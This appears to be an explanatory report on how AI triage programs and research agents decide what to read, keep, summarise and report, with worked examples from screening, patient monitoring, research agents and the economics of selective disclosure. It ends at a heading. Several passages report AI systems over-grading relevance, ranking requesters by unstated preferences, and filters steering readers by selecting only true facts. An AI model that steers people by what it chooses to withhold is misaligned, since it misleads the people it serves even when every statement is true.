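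According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading in the software group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screening rounds with the software and 1.76 without, a difference that may be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without it, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. At least one person still read every mammogram, so the trial is stronger evidence for using software to allocate human reading than for leaving items unread.

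An AI agent for monitoring patients at home goes further, because it sorts readings that people may never look at again. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 500 past readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight from 340 patients. The researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which built the agent. For each reading, the agent looked up the patient's history, medicines and earlier readings, then chose one of four levels of urgency. Six clinicians graded the same readings, with three clinicians grading each one, and the majority grade served as the standard. On the 467 readings that had a majority grade, the team also compared the agent with two simpler filters, one that used fixed limits and one that looked for departures from the patient's own past 30 days.

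| Filter | Readings needing action within a day: caught | Missed | Needless alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 92 | 12 | 52 | 64% |
| Fixed limits | 102 | 2 | 148 | 41% |
| Patient's own past | 19 | 85 | 22 | 46% |

The last filter failed because a patient who has been ill all month looks normal when compared with their own readings from last week. Kim and colleagues consider the agent's balance the best, but the fixed limits caught ten more readings that needed action than the agent did, while raising 96 more needless alerts. If missing one such reading is worse than making about ten needless checks, the fixed limits are better, as long as staff have time for the alerts and keep reading them. Kim and colleagues doubt that they would. In an earlier trial of home monitoring for heart failure, the average patient generated 35 alerts in six months that required staff to make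 contact, and monitoring did not reduce deaths or readmissions.

To compare the agent with individual clinicians, the team scored each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, and scored the agent against the same pairs. The agent recognised 90.9% of the readings that needed action and 97.5% of the emergencies, compared with 69.5% and 60% for the clinicians overall. One nurse practitioner recognised a higher share of the readings that needed action than the agent did (20 of 21), but graded only one of eight emergencies as an emergency and raised many more false alarms.

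These figures probably overstate the agent's advantage. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, which may resemble a busy shift but doesn't show what they can do when they look carefully. The standard was also opinion, with no record of what later happened to the patients. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings, and when they graded a reading again, they gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time. Two doctors later reviewed the 17 cases in which the agent had gone furthest beyond the majority and in the end rejected none of its warnings outright, but they could read the agent's reasoning while they decided.

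The 64% precision is also specific to this group of patients, in which 22% of readings needed action. If only 1% of readings needed action, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 6%.

Document screening provides another human baseline. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, often have to sort through thousands of abstracts. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020), volunteers screened 2,000 abstracts. One person working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies. Two people missed 3%, somewhat more than the roughly 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. A program with 95% recall, which misses 5% of relevant studies, would therefore do better than one person but worse than two. Whether it should replace either depends on how a missed study would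 affect the review's conclusion.

Security teams have an obvious reason to delegate triage, which is a worldwide staff shortage that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts at nearly four million. The survey also points out that an agent can fetch logs and look at related accounts before it judges an alert, whereas older systems compare the alert with fixed rules. Its own demonstration of alert triage shows that the software runs, but it used only six synthetic alerts, far too few to show how well the software works. A program that mishandles one alert in ten would still get all six right 53% of the time. Distinguishing a system that catches 95% of attacks from one that catches 90% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200 real attacks. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, somebody has to label about 200,000 alerts to find that many.

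## How AI agents choose what to read and what to report

An AI agent that answers a question decides what to fetch as well as how to sort it, whereas the triage programs in hospitals and security teams sort only what arrives. Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent whether her supplier is likely to fail within a year. The agent writes some search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list for each. The agent picks pages to open from these lists, fits their text into the limited amount it can process at once, carries some of it forward as notes, decides when it has enough, and writes a report. It can lose important material at every step before anyone sees a result.

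Losses compound across steps, so if five steps each keep 90% of what matters and their losses are independent, 59% (0.9⁵) survives. If all five steps lost the same items, such as everything written in Polish, 90% would survive, and if no two steps lost the same item, 50% would. Testing each step separately would show 90% recall every time, but with independent losses the manager would miss about four in ten important facts.

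An agent can recover some of the items it missed by starting again. Two complete runs would together find 83% if their misses were independent, but two runs of the same model probably miss many of the same items.

### From the query to the page

A query that combines the supplier's name with "financial results" won't find a court filing under the parent company's name, or a report of the flood in the town where the supplier has its only factory. Even if a query matches the filing, the search engine may rank it thirtieth, and an agent that looks at only ten results won't see it. The agent chooses which of those ten to read mostly from their titles and short extracts.

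What an agent reads first also affects what it looks for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents a fixed collection of documents for each question and changing only the order in which the search tool listed them. Each document had a score between −1 and +1, depending on which side of the question it supported and how strongly. In one test, a publicly available research agent worked on 36 debating questions, with supporting documents listed first in half of the runs and opposing documents first in the other half. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth search, the two runs in a pair were using different queries in 64% of cases and had read a different series of documents in 75%.

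A report from either run could cite its sources correctly and still lean toward the wrong verdict. In 49% of runs, the first two documents pointed to a different verdict (for, against or neutral) from the collection as a whole, though two documents are a small sample. On medical questions, where the agents searched four times, the order made a difference of only 0.24, but those tests used two fairly small open models.

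Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that predicts the scores of unread documents and gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to pick. In the debating test, it cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But it needs a list of all the candidate documents and a log of the agent's selection probabilities, which nobody has for the open web. It also can't correct for documents the agent has no chance of reaching. If a fifth of the collection is behind paywalls, the true average could lie anywhere within a range 0.4 wide, however well the agent samples the rest.

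### Language models as judges of relevance

To pick pages, an agent has to judge which ones are relevant. Developers also use language models to grade search results in bulk, and researchers have compared these grades with those of trained human assessors.

The models' grades are usually good enough to show which of several search systems works best. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which people's and models' grades ranked the systems in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.8 or higher. Agreement about single documents is weaker. *TRUE* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both findings can hold because a comparison of systems averages over many queries, and errors that affect all the systems alike cancel out. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026)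 describes a large comparison in which agreement was high overall but lower for individual topics. The purchasing manager has only one topic, so high overall agreement gives her little reason to trust the grades on it.

The errors also tend to be grades that are too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on two standard sets of search passages. When the models had to answer yes or no, they graded 19% to 45% of passages higher than people had and only 2% to 11% lower. They assigned their answers an average probability above 95% whether the answers were right or wrong, so a developer could not use that probability to find doubtful answers for a person to check.

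Comparing two passages worked better. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, its choice matched the human assessors' 85% to 93% of the time. But in 24% to 45% of pairs, the model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the order.

When an agent has room for only ten pages, each overrated page can displace a useful one. The models also tended to grade a passage lower after Yu and colleagues shortened it without changing its meaning. This would count against something like the tenant's brief note about the smell of gas. The four models are much weaker than those behind commercial agents, so the bias in leading models may well be smaller.

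### Limited room for text

A language model can process only so much text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Huang and Zhou (2026) point out in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that ten passages of 500 tokens each leave the model 5,000 fewer tokens for reasoning. When the text doesn't fit, the software around the model has to cut some of it. The crudest method drops the oldest text first, regardless of its importance.

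Huang and Zhou describe an alternative called "context triage", in which the software sorts sources into four classes: always load, load if relevant, load on demand and never load. If the sorting is too strict, the agent may lack critical information, and if it is too loose, the agent has to pick out the useful text from everything else. The agent discards the "never load" sources internally, and the manager is even less likely to look through them than through her spam folder.

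Text that reaches the model's input may still have little effect on the answer. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) cites research in which models were most accurate when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input and least accurate when it was in the middle. In another experiment, passages that scored highly but did not contain the answer reduced accuracy, whereas adding random passages raised it by up to 35% in some set-ups. Apparently, an on-topic but useless page can mislead a model more than a plainly irrelevant one. Both results come from earlier models, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

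On a long task, an agent has to work from notes, which can easily leave out weak signals. If it notes only what seems important in isolation, it will have discarded a supplier's late invoice by the time it reads about the supplier's request for payment in advance. It could save everything to files and search them later, but it could also miss something in that search.

### Deciding when to stop

Ideally, an agent would stop reading when the next page is worth less than the time and money needed to read it. It has to estimate the page's value from what it has already found, and agents often do this badly. *DoGBench* (2026) cites two earlier studies of this problem, SeekBench and CaRT. In 76.5% of SeekBench runs, search agents answered before they had enough evidence. CaRT showed that models may rely on superficial rules, such as the number of steps taken, instead of checking whether they have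 found the deciding fact.

Instructions help agents less than one might expect. In the experiments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models often rated their search results as useless and then kept searching the same source. When one of them was told it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, regardless of what it had found. Stronger models have trouble too, at least in a shop designed to steer them. In the hardest shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to buy the best product 50 times, and each time it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results.

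Running an agent several times would probably even out some bad stopping decisions. Xiao and colleagues repeated their medical searches three times, comparing the agents' choice of documents with random selection and their stopping points with a fixed length of ten rounds. The effect of early stopping on the evidence varied greatly between runs, with a correlation of about 0.1, while the effect of document choice was much more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.68. So if an agent favours one kind of document, repeated runs will tend to favour it too.

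### What summaries leave out

A summary has to leave out most of its source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the discharge summaries that doctors wrote. Of 2.9 million sentences in the notes, about 6% appeared directly in a summary, 30% had an indirect counterpart and 64% had none. An omission is therefore harmful only if the reader needed what was left out, so identifying harmful omissions requires judging what is important.

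Omissions are also harder to check than false statements. A reader can look up a doubtful statement in the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to look up, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out. The paper's test changes one fact in the source, such as a date, and measures whether a language model then assigns the unchanged summary a lower probability. If the probability does not fall, the summary may have left that fact out.

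They also note that a summary can contain only supported statements and still omit a condition or qualification that the meaning depends on. The summary can then overstate the source. Suppose an auditor writes that the supplier can keep trading provided its bank renews a loan in March. If the summary reads "the auditor concluded that the supplier can keep trading", the manager gets a firmer assurance than the auditor gave.

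Lin and colleagues cite two clinical reviews that counted omissions and unsupported statements in AI-generated summaries. In one, clinicians found 46 omissions and five unsupported statements in 147 chart summaries. In the other, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained omissions and 42% contained unsupported statements. The rates of unsupported statements differ widely, and GPT-4 is an old model, but omissions were more common in both reviews.

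To find omissions automatically, Lin and colleagues trained a program to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would have covered. A language model then checks whether the 100 highest-scoring sentences appear in the AI's summary. Two doctors reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. When another language model, GPT-5-mini, chose the important sentences instead, the average was 3.3. Requiring only one doctor's agreement raises these numbers, but the doctors reviewed only ten suspected omissions per summary, so they could not have found every omission.

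A record of what doctors chose to include was thus a better guide than GPT-5-mini's opinion. But it's still a substitute label, so if doctors routinely leave out that a patient has nobody at home to help, the program will learn that such sentences don't matter.

### Deciding whether to interrupt someone

An agent that monitors records without waiting for a question also has to decide whether to tell anyone what it finds. Kumar (2026), in *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents*, publishes a complete scoring rule for an agent that watches a company's support tickets, contracts and sales. When something crosses a preset limit, such as a contract that will expire within seven days, the program scores it for each employee concerned:

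score = 0.35 × urgency + 0.30 × relevance + 0.20 × role fit + 0.15 × confidence

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Relevance is 1 if the employee is responsible for the item, 0.6 if her team is, and otherwise at most 0.3, falling as the connection becomes more distant. Role fit measures whether this kind of event suits her job. Confidence falls if the record is incomplete or the rule has often been wrong. The program drops events that score below 0.45 and shows the employee at most the top five. After sending a notice about an item, it sends no more about that item for four hours unless the severity has increased. A language model writes the notices but does not help choose them.

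Under this rule, a contract with four days left scores about 0.96 for the legal manager responsible for it and about 0.55 for a sales colleague two links away, so it clears the threshold for both.

In fact, the threshold never removes anything for the person responsible. Kumar calculates urgency as

1 / (1 + e^−(2 × severity + 1.5 × time pressure)),

which equals 0.5 even when severity and time pressure are both zero. Her score is therefore at least 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.30, or 0.475, before role fit and confidence add anything. For her own items, the limit of five does all the filtering. If eight of her contracts run into trouble on the same morning, she hears about five.

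The four-hour rule can block new information as well as repeated alerts. Suppose the agent reports at nine o'clock that a contract is about to expire, and at ten the other company files for bankruptcy. Unless the designer has ranked bankruptcy as more severe than expiry, the legal manager won't hear about it before one o'clock.

Kumar tested the design on three simulated business settings with 200 events each. Experts judged 83% of the top-five notices worth acting on. The test did not measure recall, the share of important events that the agent reported.

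Alibaba's MAI-UI Team describes a similar agent for phones in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). The agent discards notifications that look like noise and groups the rest into continuing matters, such as a trip. For each matter, it proposes a task, adds one to a to-do list without interrupting the user, or suppresses it. It asks for approval before it pays, books or sends anything. It adjusts its later choices according to whether the user accepts, rejects or ignores its proposals. Like other filters, it gets no such feedback on what it suppresses.

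### Two agents and the meaning of "growth"

A request can tell an agent what to pay attention to without telling it how to judge what it finds. In November 2026, Sharma and Suchdev (*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*) examined how two agents handled such requests, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Every prompt asked for a comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years, with cited sources. One version added a sentence requesting special attention to long-term growth potential, another requested the same for long-term business resilience, and a third stated no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for a total of 36 runs.

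No agent asked what the priority meant. Agents adopted the requested focus in 21 of the 24 reports with a stated priority and gave growth and resilience equal weight in the other three. They also gave the two equal weight in all 12 reports without a priority. However, their criteria differed between reports, and they did not always name a stronger company.

| Priority and agent | Reports with that focus | Company ranked higher on the priority | Main ground for the ranking |
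|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, OpenAI | 5 of 6 | Microsoft in 4, no ranking in 2 | Growth weighed against risk or predictability |
| Growth, Anthropic | 4 of 6 | Alphabet in 2, no ranking in 4 | Pace of growth |
| Resilience, OpenAI | 6 of 6 | Microsoft in 6 | Less exposure to economic and advertising cycles |
| Resilience, Anthropic | 6 of 6 | Microsoft in 3, no ranking in 3 | Credit ratings |

A user who asked about growth could read, depending on the agent, that Microsoft was stronger because its growth was steadier or that Alphabet was stronger because it was growing faster. Both criteria are reasonable, and the question did not specify one, so neither agent got it wrong. Checking that the report was about growth would not have revealed that the agents used different criteria.

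Six growth rankings are a small sample. Even if the provider made no difference, four choices of Microsoft and two of Alphabet would divide exactly by provider one time in 15. But two more Anthropic reports, one with no priority and one about resilience, also ranked Alphabet higher on growth because of its pace. With all eight rankings, the chance of an exact split falls to one in 35. The agents agreed more than the growth result suggests. Most OpenAI reports called Microsoft safer or more predictable, and all of them gave Alphabet the greater upside. No report from either agent called Alphabet safer or gave Microsoft the greater upside.

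The two agents also researched very differently. The OpenAI agent opened official documents, searched inside them and cited an average of seven sources per report. The same nine documents accounted for 94% of its citations, whatever the priority. The Anthropic agent could open pages but never did, and wrote its reports from search results alone. It cited an average of 35 sources per report, and any two of its reports shared only about 5% of their sources.

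Stating a priority in the prompt had little detectable effect on the agents' research. The Anthropic agent's search terms overlapped more between runs with the same prompt (41%) than between runs with different prompts (33%), but its sources showed no clear difference. The OpenAI agent's search terms overlapped by 43% in both cases. Sharma and Suchdev could trace one criterion, credit ratings, through four of the Anthropic agent's resilience runs, in which the agent searched for the ratings, cited pages that gave them and used them in its assessment.

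A larger experiment also found that a user's circumstances affect an agent's conclusions more than its searches. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents from five model families the same task twice, changing one relevant fact about the user. On a scale where 1 means the two runs always differed in the expected direction, the search requests scored 0.15 and the final recommendations 0.83. Other language models did the scoring and could clearly judge the recommendations for only 63% of the pairs. The gap is still large, so somebody who reviews an agent's search log to see how it understood the user will probably miss most of the evidence.

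Sharma and Suchdev's study covers one task, two agents and one day. The agents had different models, tools and settings, so the study can't show which of these caused the opposite rankings. The researchers did not check the financial claims or ask any users what they would have meant by "growth". They suggest that an agent show its proposed criteria before it starts, so the user can change them. A user who already has a criterion in mind can also write it into the request.

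### Choosing one person's request over another's

Agents that handle mail also choose between people. In *Need or Reputation?* (August 2026), AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan had five language models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time, and all five approved every request, whichever country it came from, so the pilot couldn't reveal any preferences. In the main experiment, the models had to choose between two requesters who had the same academic rank and differed only in their country.

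One requester was from the Global North (most of Europe, North America and a few other rich countries) and the other was from the Global South. The researchers used 2,560 pairs of countries, four academic ranks and all three kinds of material, and presented each pair in both orders. Testing five models took 307,200 prompts. The first two columns of figures in the table are medians across the combinations of rank and material. The last column is an estimate for two countries with the same income per person.

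| Model | Chose the South when listed second | Chose the South when listed first | Would choose the South at equal income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 92% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 81% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 52% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2% | 20% | 11–13% |

The three large models favoured the South and the two small ones favoured the North. The large models' preference mostly depended on income. They nearly always chose requesters from Ethiopia or Rwanda but seldom chose those from Qatar, which is also on the researchers' list of Southern countries. The small models favoured the North even when incomes were equal.

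The order in which the requesters were listed affected every model's choices. Across all five models, listing the Southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by 4.5. The effect was largest for Llama with paywalled articles, where it chose the Southern requester at most 14% of the time when that person was listed second and at least 71% of the time when listed first. Order alone doesn't explain the small models' preference for Northern requesters, because they chose the first requester much more often when that person was from the North.

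In a second experiment, the models chose between four people from the same country at different career stages. GPT-4o picked the PhD student in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same for articles, but chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for a CV. The models picked an undergraduate 355 times, and in 353 of these the undergraduate was first on the list.

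As AlDahoul and colleagues say, favouring the requester from the poorer country is a defensible way to break a tie. But nobody had told the models to use that rule or any other, and a professor who delegated her mail would not know which rule they were using. Claude refused to choose on the basis of nationality in about 3% of its answers. The models gave reasons for their choices, but the required format put the decision first, so the reasons may not reflect how the models made them.

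The scarcity in the experiment was artificial, since a professor can send an article to everyone who asks. Several of the models are also old, and newer ones may choose differently. But some filters do have a fixed number of places. If a professor's assistant passes on only five requests a day, it has to choose between senders even if it would approve each of them alone. A test that presents one message at a time can therefore miss the preferences that decide who gets through. Small models such as Gemma and Llama are natural candidates for this work because they can run on a laptop or phone without sending anyone's mail to a cloud service.

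## When withholding information helps a reader and when it misleads

An assistant that forwards only five requests a day leaves things out because its reader is short of time. A filter can also withhold items she had time to read. This sometimes improves her decisions if the filter shares her goals, but it can mislead her if the filter's goals differ from hers, even when everything it shows is true.

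### A filter that shares the reader's goals

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) asked whether a well-meaning sender can improve a reader's decisions by limiting what she can learn. In their model, processing information takes effort, so the reader may ignore some of what she receives. The sender cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, not her effort. They proved that full disclosure is always best when there are only two possible situations to tell apart. With three or more, the sender can sometimes do better by withholding something.

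If the only question is whether a supplier will fail, every piece of information bears on it, and a reader who uses only some of the information still gets closer to the answer. With three possible situations, she also has to choose which differences between them to learn about, and she may skip one that matters to save effort.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, use the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. Each exam statement is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number between −1 and 1, and his score is 4 minus the squared distance between his answer and the right one. Learning takes effort, which the model sets at κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after, so a higher κ means the same change in beliefs takes more effort.

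Telling true from uncertain takes the student as much effort as telling true from false, but changes his answer by only 1 instead of 2. He therefore stops learning the smaller distinction once κ is above 0.5, and learns nothing once it is above 2.

Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.6. A student who receives the full lesson sorts the statements into "probably true" and "probably false", splitting the uncertain ones evenly between the two. He answers 2/3 for the first group and −2/3 for the second, and loses 0.22 points per question on average. The teacher can reduce this loss by presenting about 7% of the true and false statements as uncertain. The label "uncertain" is then slightly less informative, so it takes less effort to learn, and the student finds it worthwhile to learn all three labels. He loses a full point on each statement that the teacher mislabelled, but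 his average loss falls to 0.045.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying. When κ is 1, the teacher should exaggerate instead, for example by presenting every uncertain statement as false. The student then loses 0.17 points per question, still less than the 0.22 he loses with the full lesson.

To do this, the teacher has to know how much effort attention takes the student (κ). At a κ of 0.4, the student would have learned everything from the full lesson, so mislabelling statements only lowers his score. Even when the method improves his grade, he works harder than he wanted to. He could have learned just as much from the full lesson and chose not to, so by his own reckoning he is worse off.

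UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes another model, which leads to different advice. In it, a sender who shares the reader's goals should give a plain recommendation when the right action is clear-cut, and full information in intermediate cases. The reader then pays closer attention to the intermediate cases, and more attention overall. A triage program could do the same by writing "call the gas engineer now" on one message and passing on a disputed repair bill with all its attachments. The two models make different assumptions about attention, so a designer can't take a general rule from either. In both, however, an honest filter can have reasons other than lack of space to withhold information.

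### Learning from what the filter left out

A reader can learn from an omission if she knows why the filter made it. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study a filter that receives all the facts of a case and shows at most k of them. Let X be all the facts, I the set of facts shown, and X_I their values. The selection rule σ picks the set, so σ(X) = I.

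A naive reader takes the facts at face value. She asks how likely each possible case is, given the facts she can see:

P(X | X_I)

A sophisticated reader also takes into account that the rule picked these facts and no others:

P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

For example, suppose a filter can show the purchasing manager one fact about a supplier, either the state of its bank loan or its delivery record. One supplier in five has loan trouble, regardless of its delivery record. Among suppliers that deliver on time, 30% of those with loan trouble fail and 5% of the others do. As before, the manager should switch if the chance of failure is above 13.3%. The filter shows her only that deliveries have been on time.

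| Reader | What she concludes about the loan | Chance of failure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20% chance of trouble, as for any supplier | 10% | Stay |
| Knows that the filter always shows loan trouble | No trouble | 5% | Stay |
| Knows that the filter shows the loan only when it is sound | Trouble | 30% | Switch |

Silence about loan trouble is good news if the filter always reports such trouble and bad news if the filter hides it. A naive reader and a sophisticated reader of the second filter see the same text and make opposite decisions. A reader who assumes the wrong rule does worst of all. If she believes the filter always reports loan trouble when it actually hides it, she puts the chance of failure at 5% when it is 30%. Few users know the selection rule of a program that learned it from data, so naive reading may be safer for many of them.

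A filtering rule that is ideal for one kind of reader can serve another very badly. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a filter can show one of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The filter shows the first number if the sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader can always work out the hidden number. If she sees that the first number is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0. A naive reader guesses the average for whichever number is hidden, and her mean squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the filter always showed the second number. Replacing the 9 with ever larger odd numbers widens this gap without limit. Conversely, a rule that is best for naive readers can leave sophisticated ones with a large error that a different rule would have removed.

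Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. In theory, a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under any given rule, so designing for naive readers protects both. It is also practical, because a program can try every small set of facts and keep the one that leaves a naive reader closest to the truth. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers, by contrast, is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

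A true statement can also push a naive reader away from the truth. Suppose a building has two boilers, and three cases are equally likely: neither is faulty, only the first is, or only the second is. If both boilers work, a report that the first is fine makes a naive reader less accurate about the second, raising her estimate that it is faulty from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Ten facts about a house

Guo and Spiess tested these ideas on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated naive buyer estimated each home's value and its other characteristics from the facts a filter showed. The filter could show up to 43 facts, such as size, building type and number of bathrooms, but not the value itself. In the table, an error of 1 is the error the buyer would make with no facts.

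| Facts shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same one for every home | 0.76 |
| One chosen for each home | 0.39 |
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| As many as helped, typically 25 | 0.13 |

One fact chosen for the particular home was about as useful to the simulated buyer as ten standard ones, and ten chosen facts were more useful than all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that facts with little bearing on the home's value add noise to the buyer's estimate. Overload was not the cause, because the simulated buyer could use all 43 facts perfectly.

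But the filter knew each home's value, as few real filters would, and picked the facts that would move the buyer's estimate towards it. A filter that had to estimate the value from the same 43 facts could not steer the buyer so well. This advantage probably also explains part of the gain over the fixed lists, although Guo and Spiess prove, for a simpler setting with no hidden value, that choosing the most surprising facts in each case beats a fixed list.

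They also simulated sophisticated buyers, who drew inferences from the filter's choices using a statistical model that did not quite fit the housing market. On the real homes, these buyers did slightly worse than naive ones. With three facts, their error was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for naive buyers.

A filter that can steer a buyer to the right price by choosing which true facts she sees can also steer her to a higher price, which an estate agent might prefer.

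### A filter with other goals

Bayesian persuasion, named after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, is economists' general theory of how a sender can steer a reader by selecting information. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and can benefit even though the reader knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions.

Suppose a broker earns a commission whenever the manager stays with her supplier. One supplier in five will fail, so without further information she would switch, at a cost of $20,000. The broker knows which suppliers will fail. He commits to warning her about 38% of those and giving every other supplier a clean report. Of the suppliers with a clean report, 13.3% will fail, which makes staying exactly as good for her as switching. If she stays when the two are equal, she stays 92% of the time, compared with 80% under full disclosure.

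Her average cost is $20,000 with or without the broker's reports. Full disclosure would cut it to $4,000. The broker kept the whole benefit of the information for himself, although he told no lies and she made no mistake.

A second line of theory suggests hiding bad news should be harder than this. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that readers should treat silence as bad news if the sender could easily have proved good news. Suppose suppliers have grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can publish its grade. If buyers assume a silent supplier has the average grade of 3, suppliers with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing. The silent ones now average 2, so those with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 publish, and only those with a 1 stay silent.

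The argument requires buyers to know that the supplier has a grade and to think through the steps. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of receivers' reactions were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. A VoxEU column about these experiments concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

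This is harder to learn with a filter, because readers rarely find out what it left out. A filter may also omit something for innocent reasons, such as a length limit or a page it never found. Suppose the filter that hides loan trouble can get information about the loan only half the time. When it reports nothing, the chance of trouble rises from 20% to 33%. If it always had the information, reporting nothing would prove there was trouble.

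Competition between senders may help the reader. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models two senders and one reader with limited attention, and shows that if taking in information requires enough effort, both senders provide as much information as the reader would want. She then does best to learn from only one of them, so a sender who holds something back loses her to the other. This protects her only if she can notice that one source reveals less. A buyer who compares two research agents by their finished reports may not be able to tell, particularly if both accept paid placement.

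### When delegating is rational

An imperfectly aligned filter can still help a reader, since reading everything herself takes a lot of attention. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) gives an exact condition for when to delegate. In its model, the right action depends on the facts of the case and the user's tastes, and the loss from a mistake is the square of its size. The user can let the AI act, study the case herself at a loss of c for the attention it takes, or act on general knowledge without studying it.

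The AI knows the facts but differs from the average user by an amount b, which varies from case to case and averages zero. It also ignores how far this user's tastes differ from the average, an amount θ. Delegating is best if

average of b² + θ² < the smaller of L and (c + e).

L is the user's average loss if she acts without studying the case, and e is what she still loses after studying it, because she may misunderstand it. If L is $100, studying the case costs $40 and removes any misunderstanding (e = 0), and the AI's differences from the average user cost $25, then a user with a θ² of 9 would lose $34 by delegating. That is less than the $40 cost of studying, so she should delegate. A user with more unusual tastes and a θ² of 25 would lose $50 by delegating, so she should study the case herself.

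For a filter, θ measures how unusual the reader's priorities are. A filter that suits most repairs managers may be a poor choice for one whose buildings have old gas pipes, even if it makes no more mistakes for her than for anyone else.

### Misjudging how well an AI's choices match one's own

Users have to estimate these losses, and He and colleagues found that users do this badly. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made choices in nine problems about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for close predictions. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o.

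People expected the AI to behave much as people do. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. With 100 tokens to bet at poor odds, they bet 32 and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. On the scale used by He and colleagues, 0 means the average prediction matches the average human choice, and 1 means it matches the AI's choice. The nine problems scored between 0.08 and 0.20.

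People also expected the AI to behave like them personally. In the sharing problem, somebody who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more than other people predicted. Generous people also predicted a generous AI in a sharing problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just remembering their own answers. Experience with AI made no clear difference. Another 300 people, who predicted other participants' choices instead, projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

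Both errors make users underestimate how much they lose by delegating. With values typical of the experiment, the user with unusual tastes expects to lose about $10 by delegating but would actually lose $50. She therefore delegates when she should have spent $40 on studying the case.

A better AI can even leave such a user worse off. Suppose a user with average tastes notices only half of the AI's bias, and acting without studying the case costs her $100. If the AI is always off by 21, she thinks it is off by 10.5, so she expects to lose 10.5², or about $110, and doesn't delegate. If an improved version is always off by 19, she expects to lose about $90, so she delegates whenever studying the case would cost more than that. When she delegates, she actually loses 19², or $361.

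GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make choices closer to what people expect. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto an AI is likely to last longer, because users with different tastes can't all be right about the same AI. This tendency would also help explain why someone might ask an agent about "growth" without saying what she means by it.

### Limiting what a filter may do

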